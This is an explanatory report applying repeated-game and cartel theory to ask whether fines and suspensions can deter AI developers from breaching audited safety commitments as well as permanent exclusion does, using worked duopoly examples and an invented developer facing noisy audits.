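# Fines, suspensions and exclusion as deterrents for AI developers who breach audited safety commitments: what the theory of repeated games and the evidence show

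## The question and the concepts it needs

AI developers publish safety commitments, which are public statements of what they will test, secure, report or refrain from. Some of these are specific enough for an outside auditor to compare with what the developer did. For example, an auditor can check a promise to run a named set of tests before every release, but not a statement like "We take safety seriously." When an auditor reports that a developer broke a commitment, a penalty may follow. Lawmakers have some choice about its form, which can be a fine, a temporary suspension from the market, or permanent exclusion from it.

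This report asks whether a temporary penalty can deter breaches as well as permanent exclusion does when audits are unreliable. Auditors miss some breaches and occasionally accuse a developer that kept its commitments. Permanent exclusion looks like a stronger deterrent than fines or suspensions because it never ends. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1980s, mostly in cartels, and their main tool is the theory of repeated games.

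### An invented case

Norwell, an imaginary developer, sells access to a language model and releases a new version every quarter. It has promised to finish a set of dangerous-capability tests before each release. The tests take six weeks and measure, for instance, whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This quarter a rival is about to launch, so Norwell skips the tests and releases early. The head start and the saved testing costs are worth $60 million to Norwell. This amount is its gain from breach, written *g*, which is what a developer saves or earns in one period by not keeping its commitment.

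After the release, an auditor examines Norwell's records and may or may not discover that it skipped the tests. Skipping them is the breach, whether or not the model goes on to harm anyone. An accident alone doesn't show a breach, because a developer can run every test it promised and still have one.

### What the developer stands to lose

If Norwell planned to release one model and then close down, a penalty due next year would hardly deter it. Such penalties work on firms that plan to stay in business. The standard way to model these firms is as players in a repeated game, a strategic situation played over many periods, in which conduct today can bring reward or punishment later. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the theory's aim as finding when repetition makes more outcomes possible than a single round would.

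Here, "possible" means achievable in equilibrium. A strategy is a full plan of what a player will do after every history of play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. Most work on punishment requires a stricter condition called subgame perfection, under which the strategies must remain worth following after every history, including those in which someone has just cheated. This rules out threats that players would not want to carry out when the time came.

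The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period ahead relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.95, a dollar next quarter is worth 95 cents today, and a dollar the quarter after that is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 cents. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the player, as Modica (2025) puts it in *Notes for Repeated Games*. Benoît and Krishna note that δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues. If Norwell values next quarter's money at 98 percent of today's and sees a 97 percent chance of still being in business by then, its effective δ is 0.98 × 0.97, again about 0.95. A developer that expects to run out of cash or fall hopelessly behind therefore has a low δ, even if its managers are patient.

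Continuation value is the discounted worth of everything a player expects to receive from some point onwards. Suppose Norwell earns $100 million in every quarter in which it complies. Counted from the start of any quarter, its continuation value is

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ),

which at δ = 0.95 comes to $2 billion. (Many papers multiply such sums by 1 − δ, which turns them back into an average per period, here $100 million. Modica's notes do this. The rescaling changes no comparison between one plan and another.)

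### Fine, suspension, exclusion

A fine is a penalty that transfers money from the developer to someone else, usually the state, without destroying value. Limited liability caps the fine at what the firm owns or can raise.

A suspension is a temporary loss of market access, after which the developer returns to good standing. Exclusion, called termination in the literature on contracts, is a permanent loss of market access. Fines and suspensions are the finite penalties. Rivals may pick up some of the business that a suspended or excluded developer loses, but part of the value disappears because customers go without a product they wanted or settle for one they like less.

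A penalty's duration, meaning whether it is finite or permanent, does not by itself determine its severity. Severity is how much of the developer's continuation value the penalty takes away, which depends on how much continuation value there was. The table below shows what three penalties would cost Norwell, in millions of dollars, counted from the quarter in which the penalty begins. It has one column for good prospects (δ = 0.95) and one for poor prospects (δ = 0.6), and it assumes that Norwell earns nothing while it is out of the market.

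| Penalty | Loss at δ = 0.95 | Loss at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $300 million | 300 | 300 |
| Suspension for four quarters | 371 | 218 |
| Exclusion | 2,000 | 250 |

For the healthy firm, exclusion is by far the worst of the three penalties. For the failing firm, exclusion costs only a little more than a year's suspension, because the firm was unlikely to earn most of what it forfeits. The $300 million fine is nominally the failing firm's heaviest penalty, but no lender would advance that sum against a future worth $250 million, so unless the firm has reserves, limited liability reduces what it would pay.

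Cartel theory makes a similar distinction. Members of a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each is tempted to sell more than its share. They can respond to cheating with permanent reversion, in which they stop cooperating for good but stay in the market and keep earning the lower, non-cooperative payoff. This penalty lasts forever but may be fairly mild. It differs from exclusion, which leaves a firm with no payoff from the market at all.

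A stick-and-carrot punishment, by contrast, is a short, harsh penalty phase followed by a return to cooperation. The penalty phase restarts if the punished player does not comply with it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* describes a version in which every firm floods the market for one period. The price can fall to zero, in which case firms with production costs sell at a loss. The cartel resumes in the next period.

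### What the audit reveals

In practice, other people learn of a breach like Norwell's only through evidence, if they learn of it at all. A public signal is evidence about conduct that everyone sees but that may be wrong. In a cartel, the usual example is the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells too much but also when demand is weak. The members cannot tell from the price alone which has happened. For AI developers, the natural counterpart is a published audit finding.

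When a finding is public, everyone can tie the same response to it. This isn't possible with an auditor's private suspicion, because the other parties don't know it exists and so cannot tell whether a later punishment is deserved.

Such a signal can be wrong in two ways. A missed breach is one where the developer broke its commitment but the signal doesn't show it. For example, Norwell's auditor might sample a few test records and happen to pick only those that are in order. A false alarm is a signal of breach when the developer complied. Norwell might have run every test but lost the logs of one, or the auditor might have read an ambiguous promise as requiring more tests than Norwell thought it did.

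Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor reports a breach in 70 percent of cases where one took place and in 4 percent of cases where none did. Skipping the tests then raises Norwell's chance of an adverse finding from 4 to 70 percent. The gap between those figures makes the audit informative. If the auditor reported a breach 70 percent of the time regardless of what Norwell did, Norwell would often be punished but the audit would give it no reason to run the tests.

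If each quarterly audit has a 4 percent false alarm rate and is independent of the last, the chance that a perfectly honest Norwell faces at least one false alarm within five years is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. A policy of excluding developers on the first adverse finding would therefore be more likely than not to remove Norwell from the market within those five years. An innocent firm can recover from a finite penalty, provided it can bear the penalty at all, but it cannot recover from exclusion. Asking whether finite penalties deter "as well as" exclusion therefore means asking both whether they keep developers from breaching and how much they harm developers that did not breach.

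A penalty deters a breach when the future loss a developer expects from breaching exceeds the loss it would expect after complying by more than it gains from breaching now. A developer that complies may still be punished because of a false alarm, so only the additional risk that comes with a breach can influence its choice.

### Who does the punishing

So far we have taken the penalty as given, but somebody has to impose it, and the analysis changes a good deal depending on who does.

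In one setting, rivals police each other. No court enforces the arrangement, so the firms can only impose sanctions that they can carry out themselves, such as ending their cooperation or competing more aggressively. They cannot fine an offender unless it agrees to pay. The MIT chapter describes this situation, in which firms hope everyone will follow the plan without an official enforcement mechanism. The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement, is similar. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the companies are "going to be policing each other".

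When firms police each other, punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A firm that floods the market to punish a cheat loses money along with the cheat, so it would rather let the cheating go unpunished. The MIT chapter's solution is to start another round of punishment whenever a firm fails to join in. This satisfies the formal requirement that players want to carry out their threats.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that it is enough. They argued that if punishing one player hurts the others, the whole group has a reason to agree to skip the punishment after a breach. A player who foresees this has less to fear from breaching. The objection readily applies to AI developers. Suppose the agreed response to Norwell's breach is that every rival stops sharing information about security threats with it. If the rivals rely on Norwell's information as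 much as Norwell relies on theirs, they have good reason to accept an apology and resume sharing.

In the other setting, the law requires a regulator to punish. Once the signal reaches the legal threshold, the penalty follows, whether or not anyone would then prefer leniency. Economists call this commitment, and it removes the problem of the reluctant punisher. A regulator can also impose fines, because the state can compel payment, and full exclusion, because a government can bar a firm from selling, which competitors ordinarily cannot do.

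A fully committed regulator is an idealisation. Real enforcers choose their cases, as the California Attorney General's Office did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 with a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and courts then decide what follows. Enforcers can also settle, or back down from punishing a firm that many customers depend on. Much real enforcement therefore falls between the two settings. The distinction still matters because an argument that works in one setting can fail in the other. Farrell and Maskin's objection, for example, is strong against a pact among rivals but very weak against a statute that leaves the regulator no discretion.

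### Whose theory it is

The modern theory of optimal punishment starts with the economist Dilip Abreu. His *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) applied general propositions from his 1983 doctoral thesis to the best punishments available to a small group of competing firms, and is the source of the stick-and-carrot form. ("Supergame" is an older word for a repeated game.) His *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) set out the general framework. In that framework, a punishment is a path, a complete list of what every player does in each period from then on. An optimal penal code assigns each player the equilibrium path that is worst for that player.

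Both papers assume that every deviation is seen. In the 1988 framework, any deviation by a player triggers that player's punishment, so everyone must know at once that someone has deviated and who it was. Benoît and Krishna call this assumption perfect monitoring. For Norwell, it would mean an auditor who never misses a skipped test and never raises a false alarm.

Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti extended the analysis to noisy public evidence in a 1986 paper on cartels whose members see only a market price that chance also moves. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) then generalised it to a broad class of games, including ones in which the players differ from one another. Their method works directly with continuation values and identifies which ones the players can credibly promise each other after each possible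 signal. A claim about audits that can err has to rest on this joint work, because the papers of 1986 and 1988 that Abreu wrote alone assume the evidence contains no errors.

In all of these papers, the players punish one another through their moves in the game. Models of a regulator who collects a fine or withdraws a licence come from other branches of economics, chiefly the study of contracts and of law enforcement.

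## Theory: penalties when every breach is seen

In his papers of 1986 and 1988, Abreu worked out how much cooperation players can sustain when everyone sees every deviation immediately and no outside authority enforces anything. Under those assumptions, nobody ever serves an effective penalty because nobody deviates, so making it harsher harms no one. The only limit on severity is credibility, since the players must be willing to carry out the penalty. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes Abreu as calling the severity of credible punishments "the fundamental determinant of the limits of collusion". When the evidence is noisy, harsher penalties do cause harm, because innocent players serve them too.

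### One worst path for each player

Abreu showed in 1988 that players in a repeated game don't need complicated strategies, such as ones that prescribe a mild penalty for a small breach, a harsher one for a large breach and a different one for a second offence. He defined a simple strategy profile, which for *n* players consists of *n* + 1 paths: the one they intend to follow, and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from the current path, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment path. If a player departs from its own punishment path, that punishment starts again.

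In an optimal penal code, each player's punishment path is the worst equilibrium for that player. Let *v* be the value of that path to the player. Abreu proved that if the players can sustain an outcome in some equilibrium, they can also sustain it with a simple strategy profile that uses these paths as punishments.

The proof is short. Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium and a moment at which some player could gain by deviating. What deters the player is the continuation value it would receive afterwards. Since the strategies remain an equilibrium after every history, that continuation is itself an equilibrium, so it is worth at least *v*. Now replace it with the path worth exactly *v*. Complying pays what it did before, and deviating pays the same or less, so the player still complies. Making this replacement for every player and every deviation produces a simple profile with the same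 outcome. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, reduces the test to one inequality, which must hold in every period. With values expressed as averages per period, it is

value of complying ≥ (1 − δ) × best one-period deviation profit + δ*v*.

Checking single acts of cheating is enough, because Ali (2011) proves in *Notes for Economics 200c* that if some long plan of cheating pays, then so does some single act of cheating followed by a return to the prescribed strategy.

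So the same penalty can follow a small breach or a large one, and there is no need, in Abreu's words, to "make the punishment fit the crime".

The worst path still has to be an equilibrium, so the punished player must be willing to follow it. Players in this setting punish through their ordinary moves, including the offender's own. The path may require the offender to produce at an unattractive price when it could earn more that period by doing something else. It will comply only if the gain from refusing is smaller than the loss from restarting the punishment. A restart is a threat only if the path gets better later. This is the reason for the advice in Abreu's 1986 paper to "combine a grim present with a credibly rosy future", which Povey (2011) uses as an epigraph in *The socially optimal level of altruism*.

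### A duopoly worked in full

Two firms sell the same product. Each period they choose their outputs simultaneously, and the price is 12 minus total output. This price is net of costs, so it can fall below zero. Apart from a change of units, this is the identical-products case in *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation* (Lambertini and Sasaki, 1998).

If one firm produces *q*, the other's best reply is to produce (12 − *q*)/2, and its profit is the square of that output. The table applies this to the three relevant situations.

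| Situation | Output each | Profit each | Best deviation profit | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the monopoly output | 3 | 18 | 20.25 | 2.25 |
| Non-cooperative play | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Penalty period | 5 | 10 | 12.25 | 2.25 |

Consider permanent reversion first. A firm that cheats gains 2.25 now and then earns 16 instead of 18 in every later period. Cooperation holds if

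2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2.25, which means δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.529.

The penalty itself needs no further check, because neither firm can gain by departing from non-cooperative play.

Now let the firms use a stick-and-carrot penalty. After any deviation both produce 5 for one period, including the firm that did nothing wrong, and then both go back to 3. This has to pass two tests:

- **While cooperating.** Cheating gains 2.25 now and replaces next period's 18 with 10. The firm complies if 8δ ≥ 2.25.
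- **During the penalty.** A firm that cuts its output from 5 to 3.5 earns 12.25 instead of 10, a gain of 2.25. The penalty then restarts, so next period it again earns 10 instead of 18. It complies if 8δ ≥ 2.25.

Both conditions give δ ≥ 9/32, or about 0.281. A one-period penalty can sustain cooperation even when firms are far too impatient for permanent reversion to restrain them.

Other penalty outputs require a higher δ. At 4.5 each, the penalty costs a firm only 4.5, so deterring the breach takes a δ of at least 0.5. At 6 each, the price is zero and the penalty costs 18, which would deter the breach from δ = 0.125. But a firm could then dodge the penalty by cutting its output to 3 and earning 9, and deterring that also takes a δ of at least 0.5. At 5 each, deterring the breach and deterring the dodge require the same δ. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* (Billette de Villemeur,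 Flochel and Versaevel, 2012) proves that this must hold at the best one-period penalty. If either condition had slack, a small change in the penalty output would leave slack in both, and cooperation would survive at a lower δ.

At δ = 9/32, the average value per period from the start of the penalty is

(23/32) × 10 + (9/32) × 18 = 12.25.

This equals the best deviation profit in the penalty period, and Ray proves that the worst symmetric punishment has this property in a class of such games. Intuitively, a firm could ignore the penalty and make its best reply to an output of 5 in every period. It would earn 12.25 each time, so repeating this penalty cannot hold its profit below that.

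### Why the short penalty wins here

The one-period penalty deters a firm with δ = 0.3 better than permanent reversion does. It takes away 8 at once, whereas reversion takes away 2 per period, which is worth only about 2.9 to the firm when the penalty begins. The value of that stream, 2/(1 − δ), exceeds 8 once δ is above 0.75. A firm that patient would rather serve one period at output 5 than face permanent reversion, although either threat is more than enough to deter it.

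The harsh punishment is credible because the firms return to cooperation afterwards. A threat to produce 5 each forever would not be credible. A firm could gain 2.25 by deviating in any period of that punishment, and restarting it would not lower the firm's future profits, because the firm already faced the same punishment forever.

Exclusion is still a stronger penalty than a temporary one. Under permanent reversion each firm still earns 16 per period, whereas an excluded firm would lose the full 18 in every period. If an outside authority could impose exclusion, it would deter cheating whenever 18δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.25, which holds when δ is at least 1/9, or about 0.111. The symmetric stick-and-carrot penalty does not deter cheating until δ reaches about 0.281.

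The most effective penalty can be permanent, as a small example of Abreu's, reproduced by Ray, shows. Two firms each choose low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 if both choose low, earns 7 under non-cooperative play, and loses 15 if both choose high. A firm that cheats while the other cooperates earns 15. Permanent reversion to non-cooperative play sustains cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least 5/8 (0.625), and one period of high output by both firms does so if δ is at least 3/5 (0.6). A third penalty works from 8/15 (0.533). The offender produces the low output forever and earns nothing, while its rival produces the high output and earns 7. This is very close to exclusion, though no regulator imposes it. The offender cannot gain by changing its output. The rival could earn 15 for one period by switching to medium output, but it would then become the firm that earns nothing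 forever.

*The suboptimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames* (Colombo and Labrecciosa, 2005) finds that with strong enough economies of scale, permanent reversion sustains collusion at a lower δ than optimal penal codes do. No equilibrium penalty can be harsher than a truly optimal code, so the finding must concern a restricted form of such a code. It is still a reason not to treat the duopoly's ranking as general.

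### When a temporary penalty can match exclusion

A player's security level is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. No equilibrium can give a player less than this. In the duopoly the security level is zero, because a firm can always stop producing. A firm excluded from its only market also earns zero, so a stick-and-carrot path worth zero deters exactly as well as exclusion.

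Holding an offender's payoff to zero takes a punishment so harsh that the offender gains nothing even by deviating from it. In the duopoly, the rival must produce 12, which leaves no output at which the offender can make a profit. If both firms produce 12, the net price is −12 and each loses 144. From the next period on, each earns 18 again. Those future profits are worth 18δ/(1 − δ), which equals 144 when δ = 8/9, so they cancel the loss and the whole path is worth zero. More patient firms can accept larger losses, so they too can be held to zero. *A note on Abreu (1986)* describes the same pattern in Abreu's oligopoly, where the best symmetric punishment takes every firm down to its security level when δ is large enough.

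At lower values of δ, the best symmetric punishment leaves the firms with some profit, and harsher asymmetric punishments exist. The threshold of 9/32 is therefore the lowest for symmetric punishments, but not necessarily for all punishments. Lambertini and Sasaki's statement that no other punishment rule does better holds only among symmetric rules. Asymmetric punishments are much harder to describe. According to *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, under the best of them, the firm that earns less at first can later earn more.

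Reaching zero also requires that firms can make losses. If costs really were zero and the price could not go negative, each firm could dump 12 units for free and earn nothing for one period as the penalty. Cooperation would hold from δ = 1/8, because no firm could gain by dodging the penalty and a breach would cost it 18 in the next period. But the penalty path would always be worth more than zero, because the firm would lose nothing during the penalty and earn 18 per period afterwards.

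A milder penalty can sometimes deter as well as a harsher one if it lasts longer. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, firms with a small production cost sell at a price of zero for several periods and lose a little in each. If the price war is long enough, the present value of a firm's profits from the start of the war onward falls to zero, and the war supports as much cooperation as a single ruinous period. Häckner (1996), in *Optimal Symmetric Punishments in a Bertrand Differentiated Products Duopoly*, found that one period of intense price war is optimal unless prices cannot be negative and δ is large, in which case the war lasts longer.

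This works in the MIT case because a firm facing a price of zero cannot make a profit, whatever it produces. Where the firm can still profit during the penalty, a longer penalty helps less. Suppose a capacity limit keeps each duopolist's output at or below 4.5 during the penalty. A one-period penalty then works only if δ ≥ 0.5. By Billette de Villemeur and colleagues' formula, a longer penalty lowers this threshold to 4/11, or about 0.364, but not to the 0.281 possible without the limit. The offender can always earn about 14.06 per period by making its best reply to its rival's output of 4.5, however long the penalty lasts.

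The punishers also need a reason to act. Manea (2016) explains this requirement in *Repeated Games* when discussing a 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin. If the game allows enough variation between players' payoffs, sufficiently patient players can hold an offender close to its security level, because they can reward one another for punishing it. If the punisher and the offender always receive identical payoffs, no such reward is possible. Ray gives a three-player game of this kind in which every player's security level is zero, yet no equilibrium gives any player a payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

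Farrell and Maskin's objection applies to the duopoly too. The innocent firm gives up 8 in the penalty period just as the offender does, so both would gain from ignoring the breach and immediately returning to 18 each.

### Responses within the same period, and specialised enforcers

Abreu's theorem applies when players move simultaneously in each period. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) showed that it can fail when one player can respond to another before the period ends. In the paper's simplest example, the first player is supposed to take an action that earns it nothing that period. It can deviate in two ways. One earns it 3 immediately. The other earns it 6 if the second player goes along with it but only 1 if the second player resists, and resisting costs the second player 1. In the next period, both players receive 6, 4 or 2, depending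 on which outcome they coordinate on.

The harshest future lowers the first player's payoff by 4, enough to deter the deviation worth 3 but not the one worth 6. The second player therefore has to resist the larger deviation, and will do so only if resisting leads to a better future, in which each player gets 4 instead of 2. That milder future lowers the first player's payoff by only 2, which would not deter the deviation worth 3, so the two breaches need different punishments. Similarly, a developer might release an untested model through a cloud provider that can refuse to host it but loses revenue by refusing. How harshly the developer should be treated afterwards may depend on whether the provider had to give up that revenue.

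*Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) models a community of ordinary members and specialised enforcers, who themselves need incentives to carry out costly punishments. When the enforcers are effective enough, cooperation does best if they alone punish, and punish each deviation only once. Specialised enforcement also makes it easier for a developer like Norwell to accept its punishment. A suspended Norwell has to stay out of the market for the required time, whereas the punished duopolist has to flood its market at a loss. Norwell will come back if the business that awaits it is worth more than closing down.

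## Theory: penalties when the public evidence is noisy

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see only noisy evidence of one another's conduct. Firms that keep to the agreement still go through repeated price wars, and the cartel would collapse without those wars.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Each firm in the model chooses its output privately. The market price depends on total output and on a shock to demand that no firm observes. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the price falls below the trigger, they all return to non-cooperative output for a fixed number of periods and then cooperate again.

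The agreement holds if the profit from a little extra output is no greater than the added risk of a price war multiplied by the firm's loss from one. Nobody cheats in that case, so the firms know that a low price only reflects weak demand. They fight the war anyway, because each firm would start to oversell if low prices had no consequences. In one numerical illustration, Green and Porter suppose that the weekly price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger and that wars last ten weeks, which means that firms that never cheat still fight about one war a year.

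Noise changes the case for severity in the duopoly from the previous section, where each firm earns 18 per period under cooperation and 16 under non-cooperative play, and gains 2.25 by cheating. Suppose the firms see only a price, which falls below the trigger 5 percent of the time if both comply and 55 percent of the time if one cheats. At δ = 0.95, a price war of one or two periods is too short to deter cheating. All longer wars deter it, but their costs differ under Green and Porter's formula.

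| Length of price war | Average profit per period |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | 17.76 |
| 10 periods | 17.45 |
| Permanent | 17.03 |

If the trigger stays fixed, punishment beyond the third period is wasted, because the firms were already complying and the extra punishment falls on them when demand happens to be weak.

Firms can also make cheating less tempting. Green and Porter note that a cartel choosing its trigger price and the length of its price wars to maximise profit will give up some of the monopoly profit in normal times so that wars can be rarer and shorter. The counterpart for AI developers would be a slightly less demanding commitment. They would gain less by breaking it, so lighter penalties could deter breaches.

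### Today's payoff and a promise

Green and Porter considered only one kind of punishment, a fixed-length period of non-cooperative output. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) looked for the best symmetric scheme of any kind in the same model. Their method starts with continuation values and then finds strategies that produce them.

The theory needs a version of equilibrium suited to hidden actions. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) defines a public strategy as one that depends only on past public signals, not on what a player privately knows about its own conduct. A perfect public equilibrium is a set of public strategies such that no player can gain by switching strategy after any history of public signals.

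Any value *v* that a player gets in such an equilibrium splits into two parts. With values expressed as averages per period,

*v* = (1 − δ) × today's expected payoff + δ × expected promised value.

The promised value is the continuation value that the strategies attach to each possible signal. The equilibrium holds only if no player can raise the total on the right by acting differently today. Levin compares this to a contract in which an employer promises rewards and penalties for results. Here, however, no court enforces the promises, so each promised value must itself be the value of some equilibrium.

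That requirement looks circular, but the concept of self-generation resolves the problem. A set of values is self-generating if players can achieve every value in it using only promises from the same set. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium value. To deliver one, the players take the prescribed actions and observe the signal, which determines the value they are promised next. That value is also in the set, so it comes with its own actions and promises, and the process can continue forever. The set of all equilibrium values is the largest self-generating set, and a 1990 paper by Pearce and colleagues gives a step-by-step procedure for computing it.

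In a small example from Levin, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both receive 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater receives 2 and the other receives −1. The players see only whether their joint result is good or bad. For illustration, let the chance of a good result be 90 percent if both cooperate, 40 percent if one cheats and 20 percent if both cheat, and let δ = 0.9.

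Levin's formulas then give a self-generating set with only two values, 0.757 and 0.486. To deliver the higher value, both players cooperate. To deliver the lower one, both cheat. In either case a good result leads to the higher value next round and a bad result to the lower. A player who cheats during cooperation would get

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.757 + 0.6 × 0.486) = 0.735,

which is less than 0.757, so it doesn't pay. Cooperation lasts ten rounds on average before a bad result interrupts it, and the penalty phase lasts five. Two players who never break the agreement thus spend a third of their time in the penalty phase.

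### Extreme promises and two regimes

Under the bang-bang property, players can take all their promised values from the extremes of the set they can sustain. In the simplest case, they replace an intermediate value with a lottery between the best and worst values that has the same average, which leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. If the signal varies continuously, as a price does, they don't need a lottery, because they can let some prices lead to the best value and the rest to the worst. Pearce and colleagues also proved the stronger result that, under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must use extreme values after every history.

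In Levin's example, the penalty is larger than deterrence requires, so the players can use it less often. If they use a public random draw to start the penalty phase with probability 7/9 after each bad result, the value of cooperating rises from 0.757 to 0.8. Ending cooperation permanently with probability 5/18 after each bad result also gives a value of 0.8. When there is only one grade of bad evidence, a short, frequent penalty and a permanent, rare one work equally well, provided the average loss after a bad result is the same.

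For the cartel, the extremes are two regimes, which Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) describe in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. In the collusive regime, the firms hold output down, and a price below a critical level starts a price war. In the war regime, they produce much more than they would under non-cooperative play. A low price then makes a return to collusion more likely, because it suggests that every firm is producing its share of the extra output. A high price suggests that some firm held back to limit its losses, and the war continues.

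The stick-and-carrot punishment can be adapted to noisy evidence. Abreu and colleagues showed that two output levels and two sets of prices then describe the whole equilibrium. Unlike Green and Porter's price wars, these have no fixed length, because the latest price alone decides whether the firms stay in their current regime. A regulator could do something similar by suspending a developer until it passes a new audit, though that audit could also be wrong.

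### Harsh penalties on strong evidence

The bang-bang property does not determine which signals should lead to the worst promise. Sannikov and Skrzypacz answer this for a single possible deviation that lowers the average price, with normally distributed noise. The best scheme gives the highest promise for every price above a cutoff and the lowest, which is the full penalty, for every price at or below it. The cutoff is never higher than the midpoint between the average prices under compliance and under cheating, so a price only slightly below the compliance average has no consequence.

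When a penalty is triggered by a signal, it deters in proportion to how much a breach raises the chance of that signal, and it harms honest players in proportion to how often the signal occurs without a breach. In a cartel, very low prices are much more likely after cheating than after compliance, so punishing them deters the most for a given amount of harm.

Norwell's case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the auditor now scores each release, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point. Skipping the tests lowers Norwell's expected score by two points and still gains it $60 million. The regulator imposes a penalty only if the score falls below a threshold, which is set some distance below a compliant developer's expected score. For each threshold, the table gives the smallest penalty that deters the breach and the average cost of that penalty to Norwell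 if it complies. Amounts are in millions of dollars, valued at the time Norwell decides.

| Threshold | Chance of penalty if Norwell complies | Chance if it breaches | Penalty needed | Average cost per quarter to a compliant Norwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point below | 15.9% | 84.1% | 88 | 13.9 |
| 2 points below | 2.3% | 50.0% | 126 | 2.9 |
| 3 points below | 0.13% | 15.9% | 381 | 0.5 |
| 4 points below | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2,641 | 0.1 |

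An honest developer loses most under the mildest penalty, because that penalty deters breaches only if the regulator imposes it on weak evidence. This is the best theoretical argument against mild penalties. It seems to contradict the table of price wars because the trigger in that table was fixed, so extra severity only added to the harm from false alarms. In this case, the regulator raises the standard of evidence along with the penalty.

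The largest available penalty limits how far this can go. Norwell's entire future is worth $2 billion, so even exclusion could not deter it in the last row. A four-quarter suspension would cost it $371 million, just short of the penalty needed in the third row. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the same limit for cartels. More patient firms have more to lose from a price war, so they can reserve it for more extreme prices, and their profits approach those of a monopoly as the interest rate approaches zero.

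This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, which the bottom rows rely on, is that extreme errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. That may not be true of audits. An auditor who misreads a promise can give a compliant developer a terrible score, and this could easily happen more than once in 700 audits. The second assumption is that everything Norwell loses is a loss to society. This is roughly right for a suspension or exclusion, but not for a fine. Wrongful fines are still unfair to Norwell, and enough of them could drive it out of business, but avoiding them saves society much less than avoiding wrongful suspensions or exclusions.

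### Shared punishment and transfers

Destroyed value matters most when the evidence shows that something went wrong but not who was responsible. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies two partners who work on a joint project each period. Each sees whether the project succeeded but not how much effort the other made. They share the proceeds equally, so each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only half of the benefit.

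At one setting of the cost of effort, each partner averages 0.268 per period without cooperation and would average 0.357 if both worked efficiently. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives them an average above 0.30, however close δ is to 1. In the equilibrium that reaches 0.30, both partners work harder than is efficient, so that the project cannot fail, and any failure would end cooperation forever. If they worked efficiently, the project would sometimes fail by chance, and they would have to punish each other for it.

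Patience doesn't help the partners as it helped the cartel. The cartel could wait for ever more extreme prices before punishing, but the partners' only sign of cheating is a failure, which is never more than moderately convincing evidence. Levin's example has the same limit, since the best symmetric agreement built on cooperation is worth 0.8 at any δ high enough to support it, while full cooperation would be worth 1.

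Radner and colleagues explain why the loss need not arise when only one player's conduct is hidden. That player must receive more after good results than after bad ones, and the other player can provide this by giving up some of its own payoff after good results and taking more after bad ones. When both players' conduct is hidden, both must be rewarded at the same time, and there may be nobody to provide the reward. A regulator overseeing a single developer is closer to the one-sided case, while a group of rivals policing one another is closer to the partnership.

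When several players act out of sight, the evidence may still show whom to suspect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that players who are patient enough can then come as close as they like to an efficient outcome. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other. The players can then respond to a bad signal by lowering the likely culprit's promised value and raising someone else's, which keeps the total high.

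Players can't quite reach the edge of what is possible when the public evidence is noisy. Levin explains that a payoff at that edge would require the same payoff after every signal, so signals would have no consequences and somebody would cheat.

The partnership fails this test because one partner's laziness makes failure more likely in the same way as the other's. If a failure shifted value from the first partner to the second, the second would have a reason to want failures. More detailed evidence can solve this. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a blog post about the 1994 paper, reports that the condition almost always holds if there are at least as many possible outcomes as the two players' actions added together. For two players with two options each, that means at least four outcomes, but a pass-or-fail verdict on the pair has only two. An audit that reports on each developer separately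 goes further because it connects the evidence to one firm.

In one realistic setting, firms gain nothing from a shared punishment such as a price war whenever market shares are very uneven. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, modelled cartels that sell to industrial buyers. Each sale's price is private, but the firms can see one another's sales. Total demand is fixed, and chance affects how buyers divide among the sellers.

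Threatening a price war whenever market shares are unusually uneven doesn't deter small price cuts, even if the firms are very patient. When one of two firms cuts its price slightly, its chance of an unusually large share rises by exactly as much as its chance of an unusually small share falls. The overall chance of uneven shares stays the same, so the cut carries no extra risk of a war. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that harsher punishment doesn't change this, even if the firms can destroy as much money as they like.

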